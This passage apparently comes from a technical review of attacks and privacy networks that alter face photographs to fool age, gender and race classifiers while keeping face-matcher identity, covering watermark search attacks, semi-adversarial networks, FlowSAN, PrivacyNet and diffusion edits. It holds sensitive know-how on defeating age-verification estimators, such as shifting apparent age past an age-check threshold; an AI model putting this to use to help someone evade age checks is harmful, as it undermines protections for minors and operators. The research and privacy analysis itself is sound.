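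The simplest version sets $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0$ in the earlier formula, so the attack only imitates the features of the copy that the attacker has fine-tuned on the visible tasks. At best, this lowers the hidden head's accuracy to chance. A larger $\beta$ pushes the features past the copy's, and a positive $\gamma$ protects the visible tasks. Suppose a positive score means "smiling", and forgetting lowers one photograph's score from 2.0 to 0.5. With $\beta=1$, the target score is 0.5, which still gives the right answer. With $\beta=20$, the target is $2-20\times1.5=-28$. The budget prevents the score from falling that far, but any score below zero makes the answer wrong.

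The CelebA results fit this account. Each cell in the last three columns gives accuracy on the hidden task, then on the visible tasks. The last two columns use $\beta=20$ and $\gamma=1$.

| Hidden task | Unaltered | Imitating forgotten features | Overshooting, with penalty | Same, visible heads black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 97.7% | 89.2% / 98.2% | 37.4% / 99.8% | 49.5% / 100.0% |
| Wavy hair | 81.2% | 69.3% / 86.0% | 23.7% / 99.8% | 35.6% / 99.8% |
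| Lipstick | 93.0% | 88.3% / 93.7% | 38.6% / 99.8% | 46.7% / 99.9% |
| Smiling | 92.1% | 49.2% / 93.6% | 30.6% / 99.8% | 22.9% / 100.0% |
| Black hair | 88.2% | 89.0% / 89.5% | 41.7% / 99.7% | 56.9% / 99.7% |

Plain imitation reduced the smiling head's accuracy to chance but had no effect on black hair, evidently because the copy retained information about that attribute. Overshooting worked on all five attributes, although it was weaker on four of them when it used only the visible heads' outputs.

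The penalty mattered most on DeepFashion, a set of clothing photographs. In an attack on the garment category with $\beta=10$ and no penalty, accuracy on the visible tasks fell to 36.2%. With $\beta=20$ and the penalty, it was 93.2%, even though a larger $\beta$ should reduce it more. Accuracy on the hidden task hardly changed, at 16.0% without the penalty and 18.9% with it.

Protection was less reliable when the heads were nonlinear. In the attack on wavy hair, accuracy on the visible CelebA tasks fell to 83.0%, about ten points below their average on unaltered photographs. Because the attacker can't measure success on the hidden task, Zhe and colleagues choose the strongest settings at which no visible task loses more than ten percentage points, a rule that permits losses of roughly this size. A ten-point loss could lower a face matcher's true match rate from 97% to 87%.

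These experiments included neither identity nor age as tasks, although the door system that motivated the attack involves both. Identity might be poorly suited to being the visible task in this method. If the backbone uses signs of age to tell people apart, fine-tuning it on identity would preserve those signs. The copy would then forget little about age, leaving the attacker little forgetting to imitate.

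## Black-box search with an identity check: the FAIC watermark attack on age

Gradient attacks need the parameters of at least part of a network. An attacker who sees only a model's outputs can alter a photograph in many ways, submit each version and keep whatever works best. *FAIC-Attack* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts a visible watermark, such as a logo, on a face photograph and uses this kind of search to look for a placement that changes the estimated age but not the person's identity.

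### Searching with outputs alone

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, each a short list of numbers that describes one possible alteration. It applies each candidate to the photograph, sends the result to the model (a query) and computes a score from the output. It then creates new candidates by changing existing ones (mutation) or mixing them (crossover), keeps the candidates with the better scores (selection) and repeats the cycle.

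Differential evolution, a common version, uses the differences between candidates to decide how far to mutate:

$$v = x_a + F\,(x_b - x_c)$$

Here $x_a$, $x_b$ and $x_c$ are randomly chosen members of the population and $F$ is a constant, usually below 1. The new candidate takes some of its numbers from $v$ and the rest from an existing candidate, and replaces that candidate if it scores better. If three candidates place a logo 40, 70 and 50 pixels from the left edge and $F$ is 0.5, the mutated position is $40+0.5\times(70-50)=50$. The steps are large while the candidates are scattered and shrink automatically as they gather around a good solution. *Image Adversarial Example Generation Method Based on Adaptive Parameter Adjustable Differential Evolution* describes a variant that also adapts the control parameters during the search.

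A query returns far less information than a gradient. An attacker would need 37,633 queries for a single step to estimate the gradient of a 112 by 112 pixel colour image by changing one value at a time. A logo's position, size, transparency and rotation take only five numbers, so a search over them is feasible. However, the attacker can only add that logo to the original image, and for some photographs there may be no setting of the five numbers that fools the model.

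An attack through a surrogate model needs no queries to the attacked model, but it depends on how well the two models' gradients align. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, 2025) still describes the transfer of existing attacks as limited. A query search avoids this problem because it measures the effect on the attacked model directly. However, it needs many queries, and *FeatureFool*, a paper on attacking video models, calls the usual number impractical in the real world. A population of 50 candidates over 100 generations would take about 5,000 queries for one photograph, and the model's operator could notice so many nearly identical submissions.

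An identity check adds a second query per candidate, to a face matcher. If the attacker can't query the matcher that will compare the photographs, they have to use one of their own. They can then measure the effect on the age estimate directly, but for identity they have to rely on the two matchers behaving alike.

### Adv-watermark, the forerunner

FAIC-Attack builds on a method that Jia and Cao (2020), in *Adv-watermark*, developed for image classifiers. It blends a logo or a line of text into the photograph. For a logo pixel $W$ over an image pixel $H$, the result is

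$$G=\frac{\alpha W+(255-\alpha)H}{255}$$

The paper calls $\alpha$ transparency, although a higher value makes the logo more opaque. The search could set $\alpha$ anywhere from 100 to 200. At these two limits, a white logo pixel raises a grey value of 120 to about 173 and 226, which are changes of 53 and 106 brightness levels. A typical perturbation budget allows changes of eight levels.

With $p$ and $q$ for the logo's position, the attack minimises the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class $t$:

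$$\min_{p,\,q,\,\alpha}\ f_t\big(G(p,q,\alpha)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha\le L$$

The search method, basin hopping evolution, starts with a population of candidates, each with a random position and transparency. For each candidate, it searches nearby settings until the probability stops falling, then jumps to a random point in the neighbourhood and searches again, which helps it escape local minima. After three jumps, crossover mixes the result with the original candidate, and selection keeps whichever of the two gives the lower probability.

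Jia and Cao tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives success rates averaged over five university logos and five networks. Plain basin hopping works from a single starting point.

| Logo's share of the image area | Plain basin hopping | Basin hopping evolution |
|---|---|---|
| 4/9 | 96% | 97% |
| 1/4 | 89% | 92% |
| 1/9 | 73% | 79% |
| 1/16 | 61% | 69% |

Logo size matters much more than the search method. The population helps most with small logos, where good positions are presumably rarer. Crossover seems to contribute nothing. In the tuning experiments, the best average success rate (59.3%) came from a crossover setting of 1.0, where the new candidate takes all its numbers from the basin-hopping result, with no mixing. The choice of setting hardly mattered, since all of them gave between 56% and 60%.

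The paper doesn't give a success rate for the same logos in random positions, which would show how much the search adds. A logo that covers 4/9 of a photograph may simply hide the object. A comparison on 30 images provides some evidence that position matters, since logos in the positions found by the search disturbed the top layers of a VGG16 network more than ordinarily placed logos did. The comparison with earlier black-box attacks is also uneven. On ResNet101, the Stanford logo succeeded 88% of the time on average, compared with 5% for an attack that changes a single pixel, but the logo changes far more of the image.

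Common defences stop few of the logo attacks. At least 82% still worked against each of the three defences tested, JPEG compression and two networks that clean images before classification, apparently counting only attacks that had worked without the defence. For the single-pixel attack and another earlier method, between 8% and 42% still worked. Such defences are good at removing faint, fine-grained noise, but a logo is coarser and more visible.

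Adversarial training helped against the logo used in training but not against others. On a ResNet101 trained on images with the MIT logo, attacks using that logo at the smallest size still succeeded half the time. Attacks using a conference logo of the same size succeeded 74% of the time, up from about 60% on the undefended network.

In one test, Jia and Cao attacked a face-recognition network trained on CASIA-WebFace, a set of photographs labelled by person, and allowed the logo or text only in the areas on either side of the face. The attack still succeeded in 50% to 63% of cases, depending on the size of the logo or text. Because the network's task was to name the person, a successful attack changed the identity it predicted. An attack on age that reuses the method therefore needs some way to keep the predicted identity the same.

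The result may not carry over to systems that crop tightly around the face before analysing it, because cropping would remove a logo placed beside the face. A logo inside the crop is more likely to cover part of the face, where it can also hide features that a matcher uses.

### What FAIC-Attack adds

Zheng and colleagues changed the target from object classes to age and let the search vary the watermark's size and rotation as well as its position and transparency. They also tried to constrain identity during the search, using a method they call DDE. The abstract doesn't expand the abbreviation, but the last two letters probably stand for differential evolution. They claim that the method keeps identity more stable during an attack on age, and that varying the size and rotation raises the success rate. The abstract gives no figures for either claim and names no age estimator, matcher or dataset.

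The higher success rate is to be expected. A search that varies size and rotation still includes every placement available to a search that fixes them, so its best solution is at least as good. It may also succeed more often simply by using bigger logos. In the Adv-watermark tests, the average success rate rose from 69% with the smallest logo to 97% with the largest. A comparison would have to keep the covered area the same to show that the extra parameters themselves help.

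The definition of success also matters more for attacks on age than for attacks on object recognition. If an estimator treats each age as a class, changing its answer from 30 to 31 counts as a success, even though the change is smaller than the estimator's typical error. A success rate for an attack on age therefore means little without the size of the shift in years.

The claim about identity is harder to assess because "more stable" could mean a small rise in average similarity or a large rise in the share of photographs that still match.

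### How the identity check changes the winner

An invented example shows how a search can weigh age against identity. (This is not Zheng and colleagues' formula.) Suppose the score of a candidate is

$$\text{score}=\text{age shift}-\lambda\,\max(0,\ 0.5-\text{similarity})$$

Similarity is measured between the altered photograph and another photograph of the same person. Candidate A shifts the estimated age by 9 years with a similarity of 0.35, and candidate B shifts it by 7 years with a similarity of 0.60.

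| Candidate | Age shift | Similarity | Score, $\lambda=20$ | Score, $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 years | 0.35 | 6.00 | 8.25 |
| B | 7 years | 0.60 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

With $\lambda=20$, A loses 3 points for falling 0.15 short of the required similarity, so B scores higher. With $\lambda=5$, A loses only 0.75 points and scores higher than B. The two tie at a $\lambda$ of about 13.3. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines whether the search gives up a match for two more years of age shift, as the penalty weight does in a gradient attack.

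Similarity above 0.5 doesn't raise B's score, so the search won't accept a smaller age shift to get more similarity than it needs. But the cut-off has to suit the matcher. If the matcher accepted pairs at 0.30, A would match too, and choosing B would lose two years of age shift.

A search can also do without $\lambda$. Selection depends only on which of two candidates is better, so the attacker can rank every candidate that matches above every candidate that doesn't, and compare age shifts only among those that match. B then beats A however large A's shift is. A hard limit like this is awkward for a gradient attack, but a search can apply it with one comparison. It works even when the matcher returns only "match" or "no match", although if every candidate in a population fails, the attacker can't tell which came closest without a similarity score.

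### What a logo does to a face matcher

The more logos disrupt face matching without an identity constraint, the more demanding that constraint is. Siyu Xia, who co-wrote FAIC-Attack, also worked on a logo attack designed to make face matchers fail. That attack adds an adversarial perturbation to the logo's own pixels, by default up to 64 brightness levels. Zhu, Xia and Shao, in *Supplementary Materials for Guided Adversarial Watermarks for Physical Attacks on Face Recognition*, report how often eight matchers correctly judged whether two photographs from the LFW dataset showed the same person. The table gives the results for the four matchers based on ResNet-50, which are named after their training methods. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

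| Matcher | No logo | Logo scale 1/5 | Logo scale 1/4 | Logo scale 2/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center loss | 96.4% | 86.3% | 71.6% | 60.5% |
| ArcFace | 96.1% | 85.7% | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| SphereFace | 97.3% | 89.5% | 78.6% | 63.8% |
| CosFace | 99.7% | 99.5% | 89.2% | 82.1% |

The smallest logo barely reduced CosFace's performance, but it reduced that of two other matchers by about ten percentage points. An attacker who checked identity only with CosFace might conclude that a small logo leaves identity intact and then fail with ArcFace. These matchers are weaker than current ones, so the differences between them matter more than their absolute performance.

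Part of the damage comes from the perturbation inside the logo. When Zhu and colleagues limited it to eight levels, the center-loss matcher's accuracy with the 1/4-scale logo rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, still 17 points below its accuracy on unaltered photographs. The logo itself may cause much of the remaining loss, although a well-chosen perturbation of eight levels can also do considerable harm.

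An attack on age that has to preserve identity faces a trade-off in both the size and the opacity of the logo. Larger logos fool classifiers more often, but they also disrupt matchers more. Zhu and colleagues found that an opacity of 0.5 or more usually made their attack more effective, but that higher values can hide parts of the face. An identity constraint would therefore tend to push the search towards smaller, fainter logos or towards parts of the face that the matcher relies on less. The most useful figure from FAIC-Attack would be the age shift, in years, that remains under this constraint, but its abstract doesn't report it.

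### Stealth when anyone can see the change

Jia and Cao argue that a visible change can still be stealthy, because viewers are used to watermarks and won't suspect one of being an attack. They suggest that people could protect photographs they share online with a logo that both marks ownership and misleads unwanted software.

That is plausible for a photograph on social media, where logos are common, but much less so for an identity photograph or a selfie taken for an age check, where nobody expects a logo across the face and the operator can reject the image. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, which concerns physical attacks on face recognition, criticises earlier attacks for often relying on "visibly suspicious patterns", and the same criticism would apply to a logo on a passport photograph.

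The visibility of a change is also a poor guide to how much it alters identity. In *A Valid Watermark Is Not a Valid Identity*, Rodriguez Chivata, Ghiani and La Cava (2026) perturbed face images that already carried a hidden watermark, of the kind used to certify an image's origin, to stop them from matching. The attack succeeded more than 92% of the time at operational thresholds, with two matchers and two datasets. The images kept a signal-to-noise ratio above 47 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about one brightness level per pixel, and software could still read the watermark in more than 93% of cases.

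*Adversarial Watermarking for Face Recognition* found that a watermark and a small perturbation may each have a negligible effect on recognition, while the two together significantly impair it. A photograph that passes the identity check during the search may therefore no longer match the person if a website later adds its own watermark or otherwise processes the image.

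## Networks trained to change an attribute and keep the match

The attacks described so far run a new optimization or search for every photograph. A gradient attack with an identity penalty can take thousands of steps per face, and a black-box search can take thousands of queries. A network trained to alter faces does most of its computation once, during training. It can then alter any new photograph in a single pass, without access to a classifier or a matcher.

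The change in method shows in what the optimisation searches for. Instead of a perturbation $\delta$ for one image, it searches for the parameters $\theta$ of a network $\phi_\theta$ that turns any photograph $X$ into an altered one:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_X\big[\lambda_G\,J_G(\phi_\theta(X))+\lambda_M\,J_M(X,\phi_\theta(X))\big]$$

Here $J_G$ falls as the attribute classifier gets the altered face wrong, and $J_M$ grows as the face's identity drifts from the original. The expectation averages over the training photographs, which favours changes that work on many faces but doesn't guarantee a result for any particular one.

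### The semi-adversarial network

In *Semi-Adversarial Networks*, Mirjalili, Raschka and colleagues (2017) trained the first network of this kind to hide gender. They called it semi-adversarial because its output is meant to fool a gender classifier but not a face matcher.

The system alters the photograph with a small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. It also uses a gender prototype, the average face of all the men or all the women in the training set. The encoder receives a greyscale photograph and the prototype of the person's own gender. The decoder turns the compressed result into 128 feature maps, and a final layer combines these with a prototype again. For this last step, the user can choose the same-gender, opposite-gender or neutral prototype. The neutral prototype mixes the two averages in proportion to the training data, so it is 59% female.

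The final layer computes each output pixel from the feature values $F$ and the prototype's three colour values $P$ at the same position:

$$X'=\sigma\big(u\cdot F+v\cdot P+b\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. Since $F$ is the same whichever prototype the user picks at the end, the opposite-gender and same-gender images differ inside the sigmoid only by $v\cdot(P_{\text{op}}-P_{\text{same}})$. That difference is one fixed pattern for all men, and its negative for all women. Where the pattern has the value 0.2, it brightens a mid-grey pixel by about 13 levels out of 255 and a pixel at 90% brightness by about 4. The autoencoder can adapt $F$ to each face, but the switch from one gender to the other comes from a pattern that everyone of that gender shares.

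Training has two stages. At first the autoencoder learns only to reproduce photographs, using the same-gender prototype and a loss $J_D$ that compares input and output pixel by pixel. Then Mirjalili and colleagues attach an auxiliary gender classifier $f_G$ and an auxiliary matcher $R$, the publicly available VGG-Face network, and keep the parameters of both fixed. With $y=1$ for a man, $y=0$ for a woman and $S$ for the cross-entropy loss, the second stage minimises the sum of

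$$J_G=S\big(y,f_G(X'_{\text{same}})\big)+S\big(1-y,f_G(X'_{\text{op}})\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_M=\big\|R(X'_{\text{same}})-R(X)\big\|^2$$

The two terms have equal weight, which the researchers did not tune.

The second half of $J_G$ rewards a wrong gender prediction for the opposite-gender image. If the classifier gives a man's altered photograph a 90% probability of being male, that half equals 2.30. It falls to 0.69 at 50% and 0.11 at 10%, so training keeps lowering the probability past 50%, the point where the classifier favors neither gender. The first half requires the same-gender image to keep its gender. Mirjalili and colleagues found that without this half, the perturbations overfitted to the auxiliary classifier.

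The identity term covers only the same-gender image, although the opposite-gender image is the one that hides gender. The two images share most of their computation, so the term protects identity in the opposite-gender image only indirectly.

After training, the researchers discard both auxiliary networks. Anyone using the autoencoder has to supply the person's gender, because that determines which prototypes the autoencoder takes as input.

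### What hiding gender cost in matches

Scores from an auxiliary network would be too favorable, so Mirjalili and colleagues tested the result with models not used in training: a commercial gender classifier, a research classifier called IntraFace and a commercial face matcher. The gender columns give error rates before and after alteration with the opposite-gender prototype. The match columns give the true match rate at a false match rate of 1%.

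| Dataset | Gender error, commercial | Gender error, IntraFace | Match rate, unaltered | Same-gender prototype | Neutral | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUCT | 5.1% → 25.4% | 8.0% → 39.2% | 99.88% | 99.79% | 99.57% | 98.44% |
| LFW | 2.8% → 18.8% | 33.4% → 72.5% | 90.29% | 90.02% | 88.47% | 83.45% |
| AR-face | 9.3% → 26.9% | 16.9% → 53.8% | 94.97% | 94.11% | 91.95% | 90.81% |

On LFW, the commercial classifier's error rose by 16 percentage points and the match rate fell by 7. On MUCT, the error rose by 20 points and the match rate fell by only 1.4, but almost every MUCT pair matched to begin with. The share of same-person pairs that the matcher rejected there rose thirteenfold, from 0.12% to 1.56%. Match rates would probably fall further at a stricter threshold.

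The same-gender column is a control because its images passed through the same autoencoder without changing gender. Matching performance on them fell by only 0.3 points on LFW and 0.9 on AR-face, so rebuilding the photograph does little harm by itself. The remaining loss on opposite-gender images could come from changing gender cues, which matchers use, or from leaving the opposite-gender image out of the identity term. The experiment can't separate these causes.

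It also isn't clear how realistic the match test was. The paper's stated aim is for an altered photograph to match unaltered ones of the same person, but it reports its results without stating which pairs the matcher compared. If both photographs were altered, the shared gender pattern could have helped them match.

The altered images give only partial protection. The commercial classifier still got about three quarters or more of the faces right. IntraFace got 72.5% of the altered LFW faces wrong, so reversing its answers would give an error rate of 27.5%, lower than its 33.4% on unaltered photographs.

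### Why one network does not fool every classifier

Training rewards the autoencoder for fooling one auxiliary classifier. Another classifier's gradients may align poorly with that one's, which weakens the effect. If the alignment is negative, the alteration makes the other classifier more accurate. Some of the networks that Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2018) tested in *Gender Privacy* did this, making certain unseen classifiers better at predicting gender than they had been on the original photographs. The paper also notes that people may be able to tell the gender of faces altered by the 2017 network, in which case some classifier could in principle do so too.

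As a remedy, the researchers trained an ensemble of five networks, each against a different gender classifier. They hoped that at least one of the five outputs would fool any given unseen classifier. This requires training classifiers that make different mistakes, and they tried three ways of getting them. The first varied only the random starting weights. The second also duplicated the photographs of a random 10% of people four times. The third instead duplicated a random 10% of the photographs of Black people 40 times, because the training set contained few of them.

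The third scheme gave the best classifiers for MORPH, a dataset in which 77% of the images show Black people. Their average error was 5.55%, compared with about 6.3% for the other two schemes. Diversity increased only slightly on MORPH, where an entropy measure of disagreement rose from 0.079 to 0.083. On CelebA, the measure was 0.045, slightly lower than the 0.047 obtained with random starting weights alone.

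Mirjalili and colleagues also replaced the two gender prototypes with eight, one for each combination of gender, age group and race. The opposite prototype for a young white woman is then the average young white man. Mixing her photograph with the average of all men could change her apparent age and race along with her gender.

The tests of the ensemble used nine gender predictors and four face matchers, none of which had been used to train its networks. For every predictor, at least one of the ensemble's five outputs lowered performance. The commercial matcher and DR-GAN, a public matcher, performed nearly as well on the altered images as on the originals, though DR-GAN had small losses on one dataset. The performance of FaceNet and OpenFace fell slightly more.

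The most impressive curves in the paper come from choosing the best of the five outputs for each photograph. This requires the person's true gender and the unseen classifier's score, which is unavailable to someone protecting a photograph against an unknown classifier. The practical version picks one of the five at random, and in most cases it hid gender better than a single network did. Random choice also makes it less useful to reverse the classifier's answers, because an observer can't tell which answers need reversing.

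### Stacking the networks

Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross (2019), in *FlowSAN*, put the networks in a row. The first alters the photograph, the second alters the first one's output, and so on:

$$I'_1=\mathrm{SAN}_1(I),\qquad I'_t=\mathrm{SAN}_t(I'_{t-1})$$

The researchers train the stages in the same order. After training stage one, they run the whole training set through it and use the outputs to train stage two against a second gender classifier. All stages use the same VGG-Face matcher, and the identity term now covers the opposite-gender image.

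At every stage, the identity penalty compares the output with the original photograph rather than with the stage's own input. This matters because small drifts can add up. If each of three stages turned the embedding by 10° in the same direction, the total would be 30°. Comparing the final output with the original measures the full 30°, whereas comparing it with the last stage's input would measure only 10°.

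A geometric example shows why stacking should hide gender better than averaging the networks' outputs. If three perturbations of length 1 are at right angles to each other and each fools a different classifier, their average contains only a third of each. If a stack simply adds them, it contains each in full and fools all three classifiers, but its length is 1.73, so identity can drift more.

The table gives average results across six unseen gender classifiers, the same four matchers as before and four datasets. The gender figures are equal error rates, measured at the threshold where men and women are misclassified equally often, and 50% is chance. Face mixing is an older method that blends in a face of the other gender.

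| Method | Gender error, 3 networks | Gender error, 5 networks | True match rate at 0.1% false matches, 3 networks | Same, 5 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the outputs | 23% | 40% | 64.9% | 48.1% |
| One output at random | 29% | 31% | 65.2% | 65.6% |
| Stack | 49% | 64% | 61.9% | 35.4% |
| Unaltered photographs | 10% | | 76.3% | |
| Face mixing | 46% | | 9.1% | |

A stack of three networks raised the average gender error to near chance, and its match rate was only about 3 points lower than that from picking one of three outputs at random. That is a good trade-off for someone who mainly wants to hide gender. Mirjalili and colleagues describe the stack's match rate as comparable to that of unaltered photographs, which is too generous, since the share of same-person pairs rejected rose from 24% to 38%.

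With five networks, individual outputs matched 65.6% of the time, but their average matched only 48.1%. This is puzzling because an average of different perturbations should be smaller than most of them and so, by the geometric argument, should match more often.

A mean error of 49% also hides large differences between classifiers:

| Gender classifier | Unaltered | Average of three | Stack of three | Stack of five |
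|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 13% | 5% | 40% | 71% |
| IntraFace | 10% | 23% | 65% | 80% |
| AFFACT | 9% | 26% | 38% | 45% |
| CNN-1 | 10% | 38% | 53% | 75% |
| CNN-2 | 12% | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| CNN-3 | 5% | 23% | 51% | 57% |

Averaging three networks' outputs made the commercial classifier more accurate, cutting its error from 13% to 5%. The stack of three did not have this problem, but an observer who reversed IntraFace's answers would cut its error from 65% to 35%. If an observer knew when to reverse each classifier, the mean error would be about 43% for the stack of three and 34% for the stack of five. Adding the last two networks therefore weakened the protection against such an observer and cut the match rate almost in half. For this reason, Mirjalili and colleagues recommend three.

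They chose three stages after seeing results on the same classifiers and datasets that the tables report. On classifiers not used to make that choice, the best number of stages might differ, and three might give results further from 50%.

The match rates are now mainly of historical interest. FaceNet, OpenFace and DR-GAN date from 2015 to 2017, and the matchers in this test failed to match nearly a quarter of unaltered same-person pairs. Current matchers accept far more same-person pairs at stricter thresholds. They could therefore tolerate larger alterations to a face, but they may also respond to changes that the older ones ignored.

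### PrivacyNet: choosing among gender, race and age

The networks described so far change only gender. *PrivacyNet* (Mirjalili, Raschka and Ross, 2020) adds race and age, and lets the user choose which to change. It replaces the autoencoder with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real photographs.

The generator $G$ receives a colour photograph $X$ and a list of target labels $V_t$. For a 22-year-old white woman who wants to hide only her age, the targets could be "female, white, over 45". There are two gender labels, two race labels and three age groups (30 and under, 31 to 45, and over 45). PrivacyNet can keep or flip gender, keep or flip race, and either leave age alone or set it to one of the three groups, which gives $2\times2\times4=16$ settings. One of these changes nothing, so PrivacyNet can produce 15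 altered versions of each face.

Four terms make up the generator's loss:

$$L_G=L_{\text{real}}+4\,L_{\text{attr}}+4\,L_{\text{match}}+4\,L_{\text{rec}}$$

The first term rewards images that the discriminator classifies as real photographs. The attribute term is $-\log$ of the probability an auxiliary classifier assigns to the target labels. These labels include both the attributes to change and those to keep, so the term also discourages changes to attributes the user did not select. The matching term is the squared distance between the embeddings of the original and altered faces, again from VGG-Face. Since these embeddings have length 1, it equals $2-2s$, where $s$ is their cosine similarity.

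The last term sends the altered image through the generator a second time, with the original labels as targets, and compares the result with the original photograph:

$$L_{\text{rec}}=\big\|X-G\big(G(X,V_t),V_0\big)\big\|_1$$

This discourages the generator from discarding details that it would need to restore the face.

The weights determine how large a drop in identity similarity an improvement in the attribute term can offset. Raising the probability of the target labels from 0.50 to 0.60 lowers the weighted attribute term by 0.73, which offsets a 0.09 drop in similarity. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 offsets a drop of only 0.03, so training allows less additional drift as the classifier becomes more confident.

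Mirjalili and colleagues tested the age changes with a commercial age estimator. When the target was the oldest group, the estimator's mean error was about 20 years on RaFD, a set of studio portraits, and about 15 years on the other four datasets. Targeting the youngest group also produced relatively large errors, except on RaFD. Targeting the middle group produced errors close to those for images whose age the network was meant to preserve.

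The researchers suggest that ageing a face past 45 requires larger changes in skin texture. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is the mix of ages in the datasets. RaFD contains nobody over 45, and 79% of the people in it are 30 or under, so moving a face to the oldest group always requires a change, while moving it to the youngest usually requires none. In CelebA and MORPH, nearly half the faces are already in the middle group.

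When the user didn't select age to be changed, the age error was still about 5 years. CelebA, MUCT and RaFD lack recorded ages, so the error on those sets is the difference between the age estimates for the altered and unaltered photographs. An unaltered photograph would have an error of zero, so the whole 5 years on those sets is a side effect of changing gender or race.

The age test is also only partly independent of the training. CelebA supplied about three quarters of the training images, and the researchers obtained its age groups from the same commercial estimator that later scored the results. PrivacyNet's auxiliary classifier therefore learned largely from that estimator's labels and became something like a surrogate for it. The race test has a similar problem, because the commercial classifier used in it also produced CelebA's initial race labels, which people then corrected. Its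 error rose from about 1% to about 20% on CelebA and UTK-face and to about 10% on MORPH and MUCT. The gender classifiers, by contrast, were unseen during training. On images with altered gender, the commercial one had error rates of 20% to 40%, and the other two had error rates above 60%.

The three groups are too coarse for an age check. A 17-year-old and a 25-year-old are both in the youngest group, so the attribute term doesn't reward moving a face across a Challenge-25 threshold. The user would have to aim for a much older group. An average change of 15 years would be more than enough, but you can't tell from an average how many young faces would pass.

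### Matching after PrivacyNet, with and without its matcher

Mirjalili and colleagues tested identity on every dataset except UTK-face, which doesn't record who is in each photograph. They used three unseen matchers: a commercial one, DR-GAN, and an SE-ResNet-50 network trained on VGGFace2 photographs. They plot true match rate against false match rate but don't tabulate the values, so there is no single match rate to compare with the 15- and 20-year age errors. Each plot shows the range from the worst to the best of the 15 versions, which the researchers describe as very close to the curve for unaltered photographs. The oldest-group images must lie within that range.

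They also trained the same kind of generator without the matcher, which is the most direct test of an identity constraint in this line of work. Match rates fell severely without the constraint, so it did preserve identity, even on matchers not used in training. But the unconstrained generator also changed gender predictions more and produced more realistic faces. PrivacyNet's images have visible artefacts that might let a person pick them out.

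A matching result can mislead if it leaves out false matches. An older method, by Sim and Zhang, did better than PrivacyNet at ranking the right person near the top of a list, but worse once false matches were taken into account. The method aligns every face to one reference face, which makes photographs of the same person more alike but also makes strangers more alike.

### Diffusion models and other successors

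More recent methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. In *Identity-Preserving Face Privacy Enhancement via Diffusion Models with Cognitive-Aware Obfuscation* (2025), Zhang, Tai and colleagues preserve identity by choosing where to edit, instead of training a model to trade off the attribute change against identity.

Their method starts with a map of the regions that a face recogniser relies on. The map, made with a technique called Grad-CAM, weights each of the recogniser's internal feature maps $A^k$ by the average gradient of the person's identity score $y$ with respect to it:

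$$M=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k a_k A^k\Big),\qquad a_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in the map. A second network divides the face into parts such as hair, eyes, nose and mouth, and the average of $M$ over each part ranks how much it matters to identity. The method masks a part that matters little and writes a text prompt for the opposite attribute, such as a sharp nose for someone with a large one. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on celebrity faces, then fills in the masked area.

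The ranking differed considerably from person to person, which is evidence against one fixed pattern for everyone. However, gradients measure how the recogniser responds to small changes, and replacing a nose is a large change, so a part with a low rank may still affect the match when the generator replaces it.

Zhang and colleagues compared the quality of their images with that of PrivacyNet's using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, so lower is better.

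| Attributes changed | CelebA-HQ, PrivacyNet | CelebA-HQ, diffusion | FFHQ, PrivacyNet | FFHQ, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 22.30 | 10.61 | 33.84 | 10.09 |
| Two | 27.59 | 11.10 | 37.79 | 10.77 |
| Three | 32.12 | 11.15 | 52.91 | 11.21 |

The diffusion images are much closer to real photographs, and they hardly deteriorate as the edits add up. The generator was trained on CelebA-HQ but does equally well on FFHQ, so familiarity with the test faces doesn't explain this. But part of the advantage comes from making smaller edits, since replacing a nose leaves most of the photograph untouched, while changing gender, race or age affects the entire face.

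PrivacyNet aims to mislead attribute classifiers, while Zhang and colleagues aim to stop human observers from recognising a person whom a matcher still accepts. They checked identity with three recognition models and report that recognition remained reliable. One identity measure used the same FaceNet-based recogniser that had ranked the regions, so it was not a test on an unseen model. Their examples change noses, hair, eyebrows and lips, which gives little evidence of how well the approach would keep a match after a 15-year change in apparent age or a change of gender or race, attributes that PrivacyNet describes as closely tied to identity.

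Other successors give users more control. *Nagisa* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lets a user set broad attributes with labels and local ones with a reference photograph. The user can share the altered face and reconstruct the original from stored codes when it is needed. *Controllable face soft-biometric privacy enhancement based on attribute disentanglement* criticises earlier methods for hiding several attributes without a way to adjust the level of protection. PrivacyNet has a weight that trades matching against attribute change, but it takes effect during training, so a user can't adjust it for one photograph.

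*TEMPER* (2026) works on embeddings rather than images and aims to reduce how much they reveal about a person's attributes. Mirjalili and colleagues had objected to such methods because people can't inspect an embedding, and because a database that holds only embeddings becomes useless when the operator switches to a new matcher. An altered photograph can go through the new matcher like any other image.

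## Visible changes of apparent age: generated ageing and makeup

An adversarial perturbation of a few brightness levels can change an age estimator's output without changing how old the face looks to people. Ageing software, makeup and false beards change visible features, such as wrinkles, hair colour and facial hair. No perturbation budget limits these edits. They also need no surrogate model, because most estimators have learned to rely on common signs of age.

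A visible edit can, however, fool an age estimator without fooling people. Some estimators respond to stubble drawn on a six-year-old as if it were real, although people still see a child. These estimators are relying on a cue that people know to discount. If an edit also makes the face look older to people, the estimator is arguably working as intended, since it can only judge age by appearance.

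Convincing artificial ageing changes a face in some of the ways that real ageing does, so a face matcher may respond to it as it does to a real age gap.

### Identity losses in ageing software

Developers of ageing software often add an identity loss during training, which penalises changes in a face matcher's embedding, as the identity constraint does in a gradient attack. This loss is lowest when the face is unchanged, so it discourages the ageing that the rest of the training rewards.

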